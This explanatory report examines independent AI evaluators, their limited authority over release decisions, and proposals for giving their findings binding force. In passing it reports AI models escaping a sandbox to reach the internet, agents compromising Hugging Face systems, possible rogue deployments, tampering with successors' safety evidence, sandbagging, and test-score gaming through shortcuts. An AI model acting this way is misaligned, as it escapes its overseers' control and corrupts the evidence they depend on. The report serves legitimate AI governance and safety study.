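# Independent AI evaluators: their authority over release decisions and what happens to their findings

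## Who tests AI models, who decides on release, and how a finding can lose its effect

Independent AI evaluators are organisations outside an AI company that test its advanced models or review its claims about their safety. They check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network, whether it deceives the people who run it, and whether its safeguards work. OpenAI has let outsiders test its models before release since GPT-4 in 2023, and other leading companies do the same. But the company that built the model (the developer) usually decides whether to release it. An evaluator's finding changes that decision only if someone with power over the release acts on it.

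Developers also do most of the testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced 519 evaluations across 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside their models, and classed 68% of the evaluations as internal. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, describes a similar pattern. Company staff typically assess what a model can do, then whether the safeguards are adequate. Outsiders can supplement either stage, so they tend to contribute to an assessment that others started and will finish.

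### The evaluators

The best-known outside evaluators are research organisations, most of them nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete alone, measured by the time a human would need, and reviews developers' written risk reports. Apollo Research looks for deception, including "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. SecureBio tests models for biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Transluce, another research nonprofit, helps set standards through its head of governance, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group.

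Some evaluators are commercial firms. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would assess it from inside, with access much like an employee's. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that Accenture already had a separate deal with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses.

Governments have evaluators too. The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models before and after release and can draw on the state's knowledge of national security threats. The institute wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too young for an evaluator to certify that a model is safe. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, began as the US AI Safety Institute within the Department of Commerce. OpenAI and Anthropic signed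 voluntary agreements in August 2024 to give that institute access to their models before and after release, and in early 2025 it authorised the firm Scale AI to test models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* (2025).

A few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI models, according to one estimate quoted by NPR. Few of them are fully independent of the companies they assess. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and no payment depends on the result. METR takes no fees from AI companies, but it gets access to unreleased models and free use of products, and has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

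### From training to release at OpenAI

OpenAI has published its procedure in some detail, and its 2026 model Astra illustrates parts of it. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. External deployment makes it available to people and organisations more broadly. The model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

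The thresholds come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A capability is "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and "Critical" if it opens a route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well.

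On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company added monitoring whenever Astra used tools. That summer OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error phase of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It said it slowed down because of its own preliminary evidence about Astra and a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it cited no outside finding. After the incident, OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on sandboxes alone.

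Outside evaluators test models before public release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving them early checkpoints, which are versions saved during training and may differ from the version customers get. For GPT-5, their tests covered long autonomous work, scheming and deception, planning laboratory experiments, and offensive hacking. Some evaluators received versions without the usual safety mitigations, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do, and some could read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. With Astra, SecureBio had agreed on five business days for its assessment. It narrowed the scope and received four days.

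The evaluator then reports to OpenAI, which weighs the result alongside its own tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists third-party evaluations as one kind of additional evidence for what the company calls a holistic judgment about whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient and can recommend release, more testing or stronger protections. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025), its advice goes to the company's leadership "for final decisions". Leadership may reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the process. An outside finding therefore normally reaches leadership through a group that can only advise.

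Anthropic's arrangement is similar. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any release plans that follow from it. If their case relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a formal role in the company's governance.

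### Why internal deployment matters

Developers use a model internally before any check at public release, and the model can cause harm during that time, before customers have access. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's account by IT之家, reports that OpenAI's employees can connect internally deployed models to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure.

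*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes failures that the company's pre-release evaluations had not caught. They appeared when OpenAI gave some staff limited use of a model trained for very long tasks. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's full sequence of actions, and then restored limited use. OpenAI takes this as support for releasing models in steps and learning from each. The episode is also evidence that a model can do well on the tests that outsiders are usually invited to supplement and still misbehave in daily use. Problems can also arise earlier, during training. IT之家 reported that on 20 September 2026 a research model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access, and that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days.

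Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems used heavily within an AI company could have the chance to manipulate how their successors are trained and to tamper with the evidence the company uses to judge those successors' safety. An evaluator at the release stage would then be examining evidence that an earlier model had altered.

METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public release is not enough to manage these risks, and developers have since made some commitments that apply before release. OpenAI requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use if the model's hacking ability is rated High. Its governance framework for complying with California and EU rules covers internal deployment only "in some cases". Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of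 sabotage or automated research than any it has already analysed publicly. This commits Anthropic only to disclosure, and the model may already be in use when the 30 days begin. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) goes further, calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

Outsiders have begun to work at this stage as well. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and one researcher each from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. The researchers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises, but they were testing the monitors, and the decision to use a model internally stayed with the companies.

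### Six steps of authority

Arguments about how much power evaluators should have often run together things that a developer could grant separately. From weakest to strongest:

1. Access. The evaluator can test the model or read the evidence about it. This adds knowledge and obliges nobody to listen.
2. A hearing. The finding reaches the people who will decide, before they decide.
3. The right to publish. Customers, legislators and the developer's own staff learn of the finding whether or not the developer likes it, which also gives the developer a reason to take the hearing seriously.
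4. A duty on the developer to answer. It must state what it will do about the finding and why. It can still refuse, but its reasons go on record and others can check them against what happens later.
5. Power to delay. The release waits for a set period or until a test is complete. The developer keeps the decision but can no longer use a launch date to cut the test short.
6. A veto. The release does not happen until the holder of the veto agrees, so the work of persuasion falls on the developer.

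Actual arrangements skip steps. Anthropic's outside reviewers may publish anything except confidential information, and they may criticize how Anthropic treated them. But they receive the risk report around the time the board does, after the chief executive has approved it, and then have 30 days to comment. They have the third step, publishing, without a guarantee of the second, informing the decision. Anthropic says it will try to complete the outside review before the board's. OpenAI's testers are closer to the opposite position. Their results can inform the release decision, but their contracts require OpenAI's written approval before they publish.

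The fourth step has at least one voluntary precedent. Before its 2025 release of the gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its experiments on how dangerous a malicious user could make the models through further training. It recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the rest. Neither company's published procedure lets an outside evaluator delay or veto a release. That power would have to come from a contract or a statute.

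### How a finding loses its effect

The simplest way for a finding to be lost is for nobody to ask evaluators to look for it. Developers largely choose whom to invite and what to ask. By default, OpenAI gives outsiders models that it intends to make public or production-ready, so they may never test a model meant only for staff. Anthropic commits to a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions, or if the trust asks for one.

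Even when evaluators get access, it may be too narrow or come too late. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, which allows evaluators to send queries and read the answers, from grey-box access to some of the model's internal workings and white-box access to all of them, including the ability to retrain the model. Most outside evaluators get black-box access, and sampling answers can miss a dangerous capability. Evaluators may also have too little time. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The voluntary standard AEF-1 suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, five times what SecureBio got with Astra, and the UK institute's most thorough tier of testing can take several weeks. Daniel Kokotajlo,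 a former OpenAI researcher, attributed the haste to the companies having "all the bargaining power".

Redaction, the removal of text at the developer's request, happens after the evaluator has reached a finding. Sample contract terms published by OpenAI treat the output of unreleased models as confidential, along with any work the evaluator produced by using them. Under these terms, OpenAI can withhold the evidence for a finding until the model is public, when the finding can no longer affect the release. Anthropic commits to disclosing each redaction in its public risk reports, so readers at least know that text is missing, and it asks reviewers to say whether that text bears on their disagreements with the company.

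A sound finding can also become outdated. The evaluator tests a snapshot of the model, but training continues, so the released model differs from the one tested. Even if the model doesn't change, better tools or a bigger computing budget after release can make it more capable than the tests showed. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests by the UK institute in which raising the computing budget per attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance on hacking tasks by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

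A developer can also override a finding, which means hearing it, perhaps answering it, and going ahead anyway. The procedures above don't forbid this, and sometimes it will be the right decision, because evaluators make mistakes too. But outsiders can seldom tell whether a developer ignored a finding or quietly fixed the problem. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues examined 179 outside findings of significant risk and found no specific, proportionate public response from the company to 154 of them. Their method counts only mitigations that a company documented and credited to the finding, so it will miss quiet fixes.

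Finally, a developer can dismiss or transfer the employees who pass information to evaluators. Evaluators depend on these insiders to tell them which documents exist and which tests went badly, so they can lose that information even if no report is changed. Anthropic's policy offers some protection against this. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk reports, staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These promises cover Anthropic's own staff, and the policy gives no such protection to an outside evaluator whom the company doesn't invite back.

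## The case for evaluators who advise while developers decide

Many people who want outsiders to test AI models think the developer should still decide what to release. They would give evaluators access, a chance to be heard and some right to publish. OpenAI runs its outside testing this way, and the Frontier Model Forum describes a similar practice among its member companies. Some evaluators have also said they have no oversight role.

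### What the industry asks of outsiders

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, states that outside assessments can complement a company's safety processes and governance but do not replace them. It lists their functions as confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor may rerun a test, which is most useful when the result was surprising or the score was close to a danger threshold. The assessor may also check the test's design, since a quiz on pathogens might measure general knowledge of microbiology and show little about the ability to build a weapon. In a broader review, the assessor examines how the developer got from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe, looking for errors such as treating a failure to find danger as proof that there is none.

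Robustness means testing the same safety claim in a different way. Evaluators use their own methods or try to break the safeguards as a criminal would. If teams with different methods reach similar conclusions, the developer has better grounds for confidence. Supplementation is closer to consulting. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test for the company's internal use without judging any of its claims.

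All three functions give the developer information. The Forum wants assessments to produce recommendations that can "meaningfully inform developer decision-making", and it lets developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessments go.

### Responsibility and the whole picture

One argument for this arrangement is that a release decision involves more than evaluation results. OpenAI's governance framework lists model evaluations alongside outside research, market analyses, expert advice, experience with models already in use and investigations of serious incidents. An evaluator who has spent two weeks testing a model's hacking ability knows one part of this well, but may not know what monitoring the company will run after launch or how quickly it could withdraw the model.

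Sometimes only the developer can run an experiment. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its gpt-oss experiments rather than repeat them, because few organisations outside the major AI companies had the necessary infrastructure and expertise. The review took several weeks and led the company to change the experiments.

The other half of the argument is about liability. If a released model causes harm, the injured parties will pursue the company that released it. If an evaluator had made the final decision, the developer could defend itself by saying that somebody else approved the model. The developer loses that defence if it both makes the decision and bears the liability.

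Developers control much of what evaluators can know, which weakens the argument that developers should decide because they know more about their models. An evaluator with an employee's level of access could see most of what the company's own safety staff see. This criticism doesn't affect the argument that developers should decide because they are liable for harm, but that argument depends on whether they would really pay for the harm.

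### What a veto might cost in cooperation

Evaluators need unreleased models, internal documents and candid conversations with staff. Unless a law compels the developer to provide these, evaluators can get them only with its consent. A developer that shows an awkward document to an adviser risks an argument and perhaps some bad publicity, but an evaluator with a veto could block the launch. A developer facing a veto would therefore have reason to send every request through its lawyers and share as little as possible.

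Advisers have obtained deep access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with nonpublic information about how the companies used them. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that agents in use inside these companies were able to launch a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without any human knowing, and that they had a motive to do so. METR (2026) also disclosed that OpenAI had supplied a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one, and access to the model's raw chain of thought.

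This cooperation can affect how evaluators write their reports. After agents running on OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure, researchers from METR and Redwood investigated at OpenAI. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that the investigation, planned for two days, took six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They praised the access and stood by their findings, but said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. METR showed similar restraint in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), where it tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies.

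Evaluators who only advise can get access from developers, but they may soften their reports for fear of not getting it again. It is less clear whether developers would give less access to an evaluator with a veto. The argument that they would assumes that access is voluntary, and it is much weaker once a law requires developers to provide it.

### Publication as pressure

An evaluator without a veto can still influence a release through customers, who can decline to buy the model, investors, who can sell their shares, and governments, which can investigate. OpenAI made a mild version of this case in November 2026, when it announced agreements with outside assessors. In a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company said that public reporting could give people "a clearer view" of how AI companies evaluate and manage risks. OpenAI's *Helping build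 shared standards for advanced AI* adds that governments could use shared methods and trusted evidence to act together. The evaluator SecureBio also describes its job as informing decision-makers.

If each developer decides for itself, a hospital and a game studio can respond differently to the same finding, which may be reasonable. A veto imposes one answer on both. A mistaken finding may also do less damage if other evaluators can dispute it before everyone has acted on it.

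Readers need to understand what an evaluation result means. In its May 2026 guidance, OpenAI asked evaluators to state whether a test supports a claim about what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards hold, or how it compares with other models, and to report their checks for distortions. A customer who saw only METR's first-pass estimate for GPT-5.4 would have badly overrated the model. That estimate was that it could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but it fell to about six hours after reviewers discounted successes that came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests.

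The findings also have to be published, preferably in the evaluator's own words. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Public pressure is weakest during internal deployment, when customers have no product to refuse and may not know the model exists.

### Lobbying, caution and capture

The argument that a veto would corrupt an evaluator is partly a prediction that the power to block a product worth billions of dollars would attract intense lobbying, including over who runs the evaluator and how it sets its thresholds. Rivals might lobby too, hoping to delay a competitor's release.

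An evaluator with a veto would also be blamed more for approving a harmful model than for blocking a safe one, because the people a blocked model would have helped might never find out. An evaluator worried about its own survival would therefore tend to block too many models. Capture has the opposite effect. When the evaluator and the developer draw on the same small group of specialists and deal with each other repeatedly, the evaluator may come to share the developer's assumptions, or its staff may hope to work for the developer.

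The Frontier Model Forum reports that few people combine skill in drawing out a model's capabilities with deep knowledge of a risk area, that outside evaluators' methods vary in quality, and that missing technical standards make results hard to compare. These points support an advisory role for evaluators, though the Forum does not draw that conclusion. An evaluator with a veto would have few settled rules to cite when a company or a politician pressured it.

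The prediction that evaluators with power over releases would be too cautious is stronger than the prediction that developers would capture them. An adviser's false alarm doesn't by itself stop a release, but capture is already a problem for advisers. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". That dependence arises when developers choose their evaluators, and keeping evaluators as advisers wouldn't remove it.

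### Why METR refused the title of auditor

METR's early history appears to support the advisory view. After its staff tested GPT-4 and Claude, some people thought METR was auditing the companies that developed them. METR published a clarification saying it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight or accountability, and it described the exercises as informal pilots or research collaborations.

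METR had practical reasons for not acting as an auditor. It worked under non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that its findings would inform the decision to deploy. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. With GPT-4, the testers could not retrain the model and never received the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. METR's top priority was the science of evaluation, and it did not need to be an auditor to design tests that it hoped a government, a company's own team or another outside body could use.

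This position is narrower than the industry's. METR refused the title because the public might have relied on a check that did not exist. In the same clarification, it said that third-party evaluators with formal arrangements and guaranteed access were important, and that it might become one.

Much of that account is now out of date. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October 2026 that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out how outsiders should investigate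 a company's internal incidents and its control over its own agents. At Anthropic, METR now has most of the access and freedom to publish that it lacked in its first pilots, but it still has no power over release.

### OpenAI's rules for outside testing

OpenAI's published terms have become more favourable to evaluators over the past year. In November 2025 the company described three kinds of outside work: independent tests, reviews of its methods, and "probing" by subject experts. For GPT-5, a panel of experts tested biological scenarios on a version of the model that would answer any request, then scored how much it would help a novice. All assessors signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed their work before publication for both confidentiality and factual accuracy. One sample clause lifts the confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the finding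 is of little use to anyone making decisions about that model.

The principles of September 2026 give assessors a wider scope. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that they build on two definitions. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks, and states the assumptions, uncertainties and remaining risk. Assessors would examine whether the evidence supports the case and whether staff kept to its conditions. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* listed critical safeguards, dangerous capabilities and serious misalignment incidents as the other areas for assessment.

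Under these principles, the developer and assessors agree on scope and access before testing begins, within legal, security and intellectual property limits. Assessors disclose their methods and conflicts of interest and control their own findings. The developer gets time to fix problems before publication and may request redactions. This delay is sensible when a report describes a working attack, since early publication would help attackers, but it could also hold back a warning until after the launch.

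The negotiations had not yet produced terms that matched the principles. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. OpenAI told Reuters it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months, under terms Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI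 declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second assessment in early 2027, which would cover how evaluation results inform release decisions. The advisory view depends on evaluation results informing those decisions, and outsiders have had little chance to examine how they do.

### A judge with an interest in the result

The main objection is that the party with the most to gain from a release is the one weighing the warning. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar objection to the November agreements, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not leave OpenAI with the final say on much of what the assessors examine. The same problem affects the release decision, because revenue from a launch arrives quickly and goes to the developer, while the harm is uncertain and falls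 largely on other people. Even staff acting in good faith will find it easy to believe that a warning is exaggerated when they have worked on a model for months and face a launch date.

Defenders of the advisory model can reply that developers face legal and reputational consequences for their mistakes. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Developers also have reputations to protect, and OpenAI announced its new assessors amid political pressure and falling public approval. An outside finding can make both the legal and the reputational damage worse, because a written warning that the company overrode may later help show in court that it knew of the danger.

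This reply is convincing for failures that a company can survive and learn from, but much less so for the harms that OpenAI calls severe. A company may be unable to pay for harm on that scale, so the prospect of a lawsuit deters it less than it should, and compensation would not undo any deaths. A cautious legal department also has a reason to advise against commissioning the test, because a warning could be used as evidence against the company.

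OpenAI no longer proposes to rely on liability and reputation alone. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Such a law could require developers to test their models and answer for the results while leaving the release decision with them.

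## The case for giving outside findings binding force

As long as developers control release decisions, they also decide whether to act on warnings about their own models. Two groups find this unacceptable because they think a finding protects the public only if someone other than the developer can enforce it. The first wants to make evaluation a legally backed profession. The second thinks evaluation without such authority does more harm than good, and that evaluators should campaign for strict rules instead.

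### Auditing as a profession

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, sets out a detailed plan for professional evaluation. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, though they do not necessarily endorse every claim. The paper defines an audit as outside experts using non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to measure its practices against relevant standards. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information would not replace audits, because many important details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret.

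They want auditors to examine the whole company, since an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the danger. The company may run a riskier version internally, or give the model a new tool after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may help carry them out as part of an agent that works through many steps. A company that guards its public product well may also fail to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief could run the weights without any of the safeguards.

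Cheaper audits rule out fewer of these errors. The paper therefore proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much readers can conclude from an audit.

| Level | What the auditors do | What a reader could conclude | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Test several versions of one system for a few weeks, with a little internal information | They looked for a particular danger and found no evidence of it | Abilities that take skill to draw out, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment |
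| 2. Moderate | Work for months, repeat some of the company's tests, read decision records and interview staff | The company ran those tests as described and followed its own release procedure | Problems in areas they did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Monitor the company for years, with full access to its models and authority to examine anything | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
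| 4. Very high | Verify continuously, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it has tried to evade them | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered only level 1 achievable immediately, and they recommended it as the minimum for frontier developers, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 4 is meant for cases as demanding as an agreement between the United States and China, in which neither side would trust the other's claims.

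The levels mostly rank how strongly an audit can support a claim that a model is safe. An auditor who sees a model write a working cyberattack in the first week can report it without years of monitoring. A rule that stopped a release after a clear demonstration of danger could therefore start with short audits, but requiring proof of safety before release would need the upper levels, which do not yet exist.

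### Lessons from finance and aviation

Financial auditing shows that outsiders can read a company's most sensitive records and publish a conclusion that others rely on. Brundage and colleagues would treat a system card like a set of accounts, and a developer's safety measures like the internal controls that an accountant checks. They also borrow the distinction between error and fraud, because ordinary audits have a poor record of detecting fraud. If a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion.

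The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a critical audit would have risked the consulting fees as well as the audit fee. After Enron collapsed, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit body for AI. The body could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation, and government would approve its standards. They also want limits on consulting, waiting periods for staff who move between auditor and developer, and ways of paying auditors that do not depend on the company under audit.

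In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI evaluation to bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund.

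The paper draws on aviation's approval of designs before use, its mandatory accident reporting, and the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. The US regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Of the Boeing employees meant to represent the regulator's interests, 39% reported undue pressure from managers and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people. Brundage and colleagues conclude that a manufacturer under commercial pressure should not certify itself, and that a regulator without its own experts ends up approving whatever it receives.

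Much of what this plan makes compulsory applies to the auditors. Even at level 4, they can examine the company but cannot stop a release. The paper recommends that governments require audits before they buy AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence. It discusses a general legal duty but does not settle what standard a company should have to meet, and it notes that existing rules contain few substantive standards. A developer could fail an audit and launch anyway, losing some customers and perhaps its insurance.

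People who work on these rules disagree about how a legal duty would affect the quality of audits. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment is done to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, worries more about companies that test voluntarily for show, and thinks strong requirements would prevent this. Much depends on who checks the audits. Companies will supply only a report if that is all the law requires, but an overseer that could repeat an audit and punish a careless auditor would make it harder for them to get away with doing the minimum.

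### Thresholds and the power to say no

A risk threshold is a developer's promise about its own conduct. The developer sets the threshold, interprets the tests, judges the safeguards and can later revise the threshold. The promise can fail at any of these points without the developer breaking a rule.

Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argued in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that private companies must not decide alone what is "safe enough". They wrote after Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks. They pointed out that food and drug manufacturers are not the sole judges of their products' safety. They want governments, academics and civil society groups to help set the thresholds and to warn as models approach them.

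Helping to set a threshold does not give anyone the power to enforce it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop or limit the action while that can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to act. Outside evaluators can detect problems and do some of the challenging.

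Anthropic has cited bank supervision as a model for its plan to give evaluators the same access as employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that the plan omits what makes bank supervision work: a bank cannot stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it, the steps from a question to a warning to an order are known in advance, and the supervisor can act, for instance by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators inside a company have the same access as staff doing similar work, keep editorial control and publish at least quarterly. An evaluator on those terms would learn a great deal and could publish most of it, but would still be what Rosenbacke and colleagues call an auditor.

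One proposal is for a supervisor paid from a fund that all participating developers contribute to. A concern would go to a named executive, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The supervisor could stop a developer from starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox. A contract could establish this arrangement before any law did. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's clearing house examined its member banks by agreement and expelled those that failed.

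Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a contract is weakest in the cases that matter most, because a developer that could lose years of work to a stop can withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. A stop that applied to one company would also give its rivals an advantage, so Rosenbacke and colleagues would bring the contract into force only once a set number of developers had signed. They expect lasting oversight to need legislation, but they also describe a supervisor that had legal powers and was still ineffective. The Swiss regulator FINMA worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

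At least one leading developer now accepts that the government should be able to block a release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules modelled on those of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government would then decide, based on their findings, whether to block or reverse a release, with safeguards against political favouritism.

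The effect of giving outside findings binding force depends on the threshold for using it. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the company's later draft bill reserves the power to halt models for imminent risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A finding below that threshold would leave the developer free to proceed. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, had said earlier in the year that only robust measures would change companies' incentives to test for problems and fix them.

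### Evaluation without authority as a harm

Some campaigners who want governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, think current evaluation is harmful. Their argument has four main premises.

The first argument is that testing for dangerous capabilities reduces risk only if a bad result stops the developer from building or releasing the model. In its published account of how its work would help, Apollo assumed that regulations would require independent audits, and action when an audit raised concerns. The campaigners say that no such regulations exist. They also knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked, delayed or constrained.

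The second premise is that evaluation takes up people and money. It has become a popular career for people who fear an AI catastrophe and want to work between research and policy. The campaigners think these people could have been pushing for the missing regulations instead.

The third argument concerns the burden of proof. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but they disagree about how likely this is and how to prevent it. The campaigners therefore think a developer should have to prove that its research is safe before continuing it. Evaluation before release instead puts the burden on outsiders, because the model is released unless they demonstrate a danger. Outsiders with a few days and limited access will often find nothing, but that does not prove the model is safe.

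The campaigners' fourth argument is that evaluators lend developers credibility. The companies control access, timing and confidentiality terms, staff move between the two kinds of organisation, and evaluators advertise the companies as partners. When evaluators say little about extinction, outsiders may conclude that the situation is not urgent. The campaigners conclude that evaluation should get no further investment and perhaps should stop, and that funders should pay for public warnings and lobbying instead.

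AI researcher Richard Ngo had raised a milder version of this worry in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* (2024). He feared that much of the work rested on the reasoning that something must be done and evaluation is something. In his view, many proposals did not measure anything that scientists could measure rigorously, because a model's effect on the world depends heavily on the society that uses it.

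Defenders of evaluation reply that any stronger rule would need the evidence that tests supply. Legislators struggle to pass a requirement when nobody knows how to check compliance. If competent evaluators already exist, a law only has to require what companies now do voluntarily. According to Amodei, Anthropic backed only transparency laws until the hacking ability of its Claude Mythos Preview model, among other evidence, convinced it that the risks were definite enough for binding ones. This supports the claim that evidence changes policy, but it does not show that the evidence had to come from outsiders.

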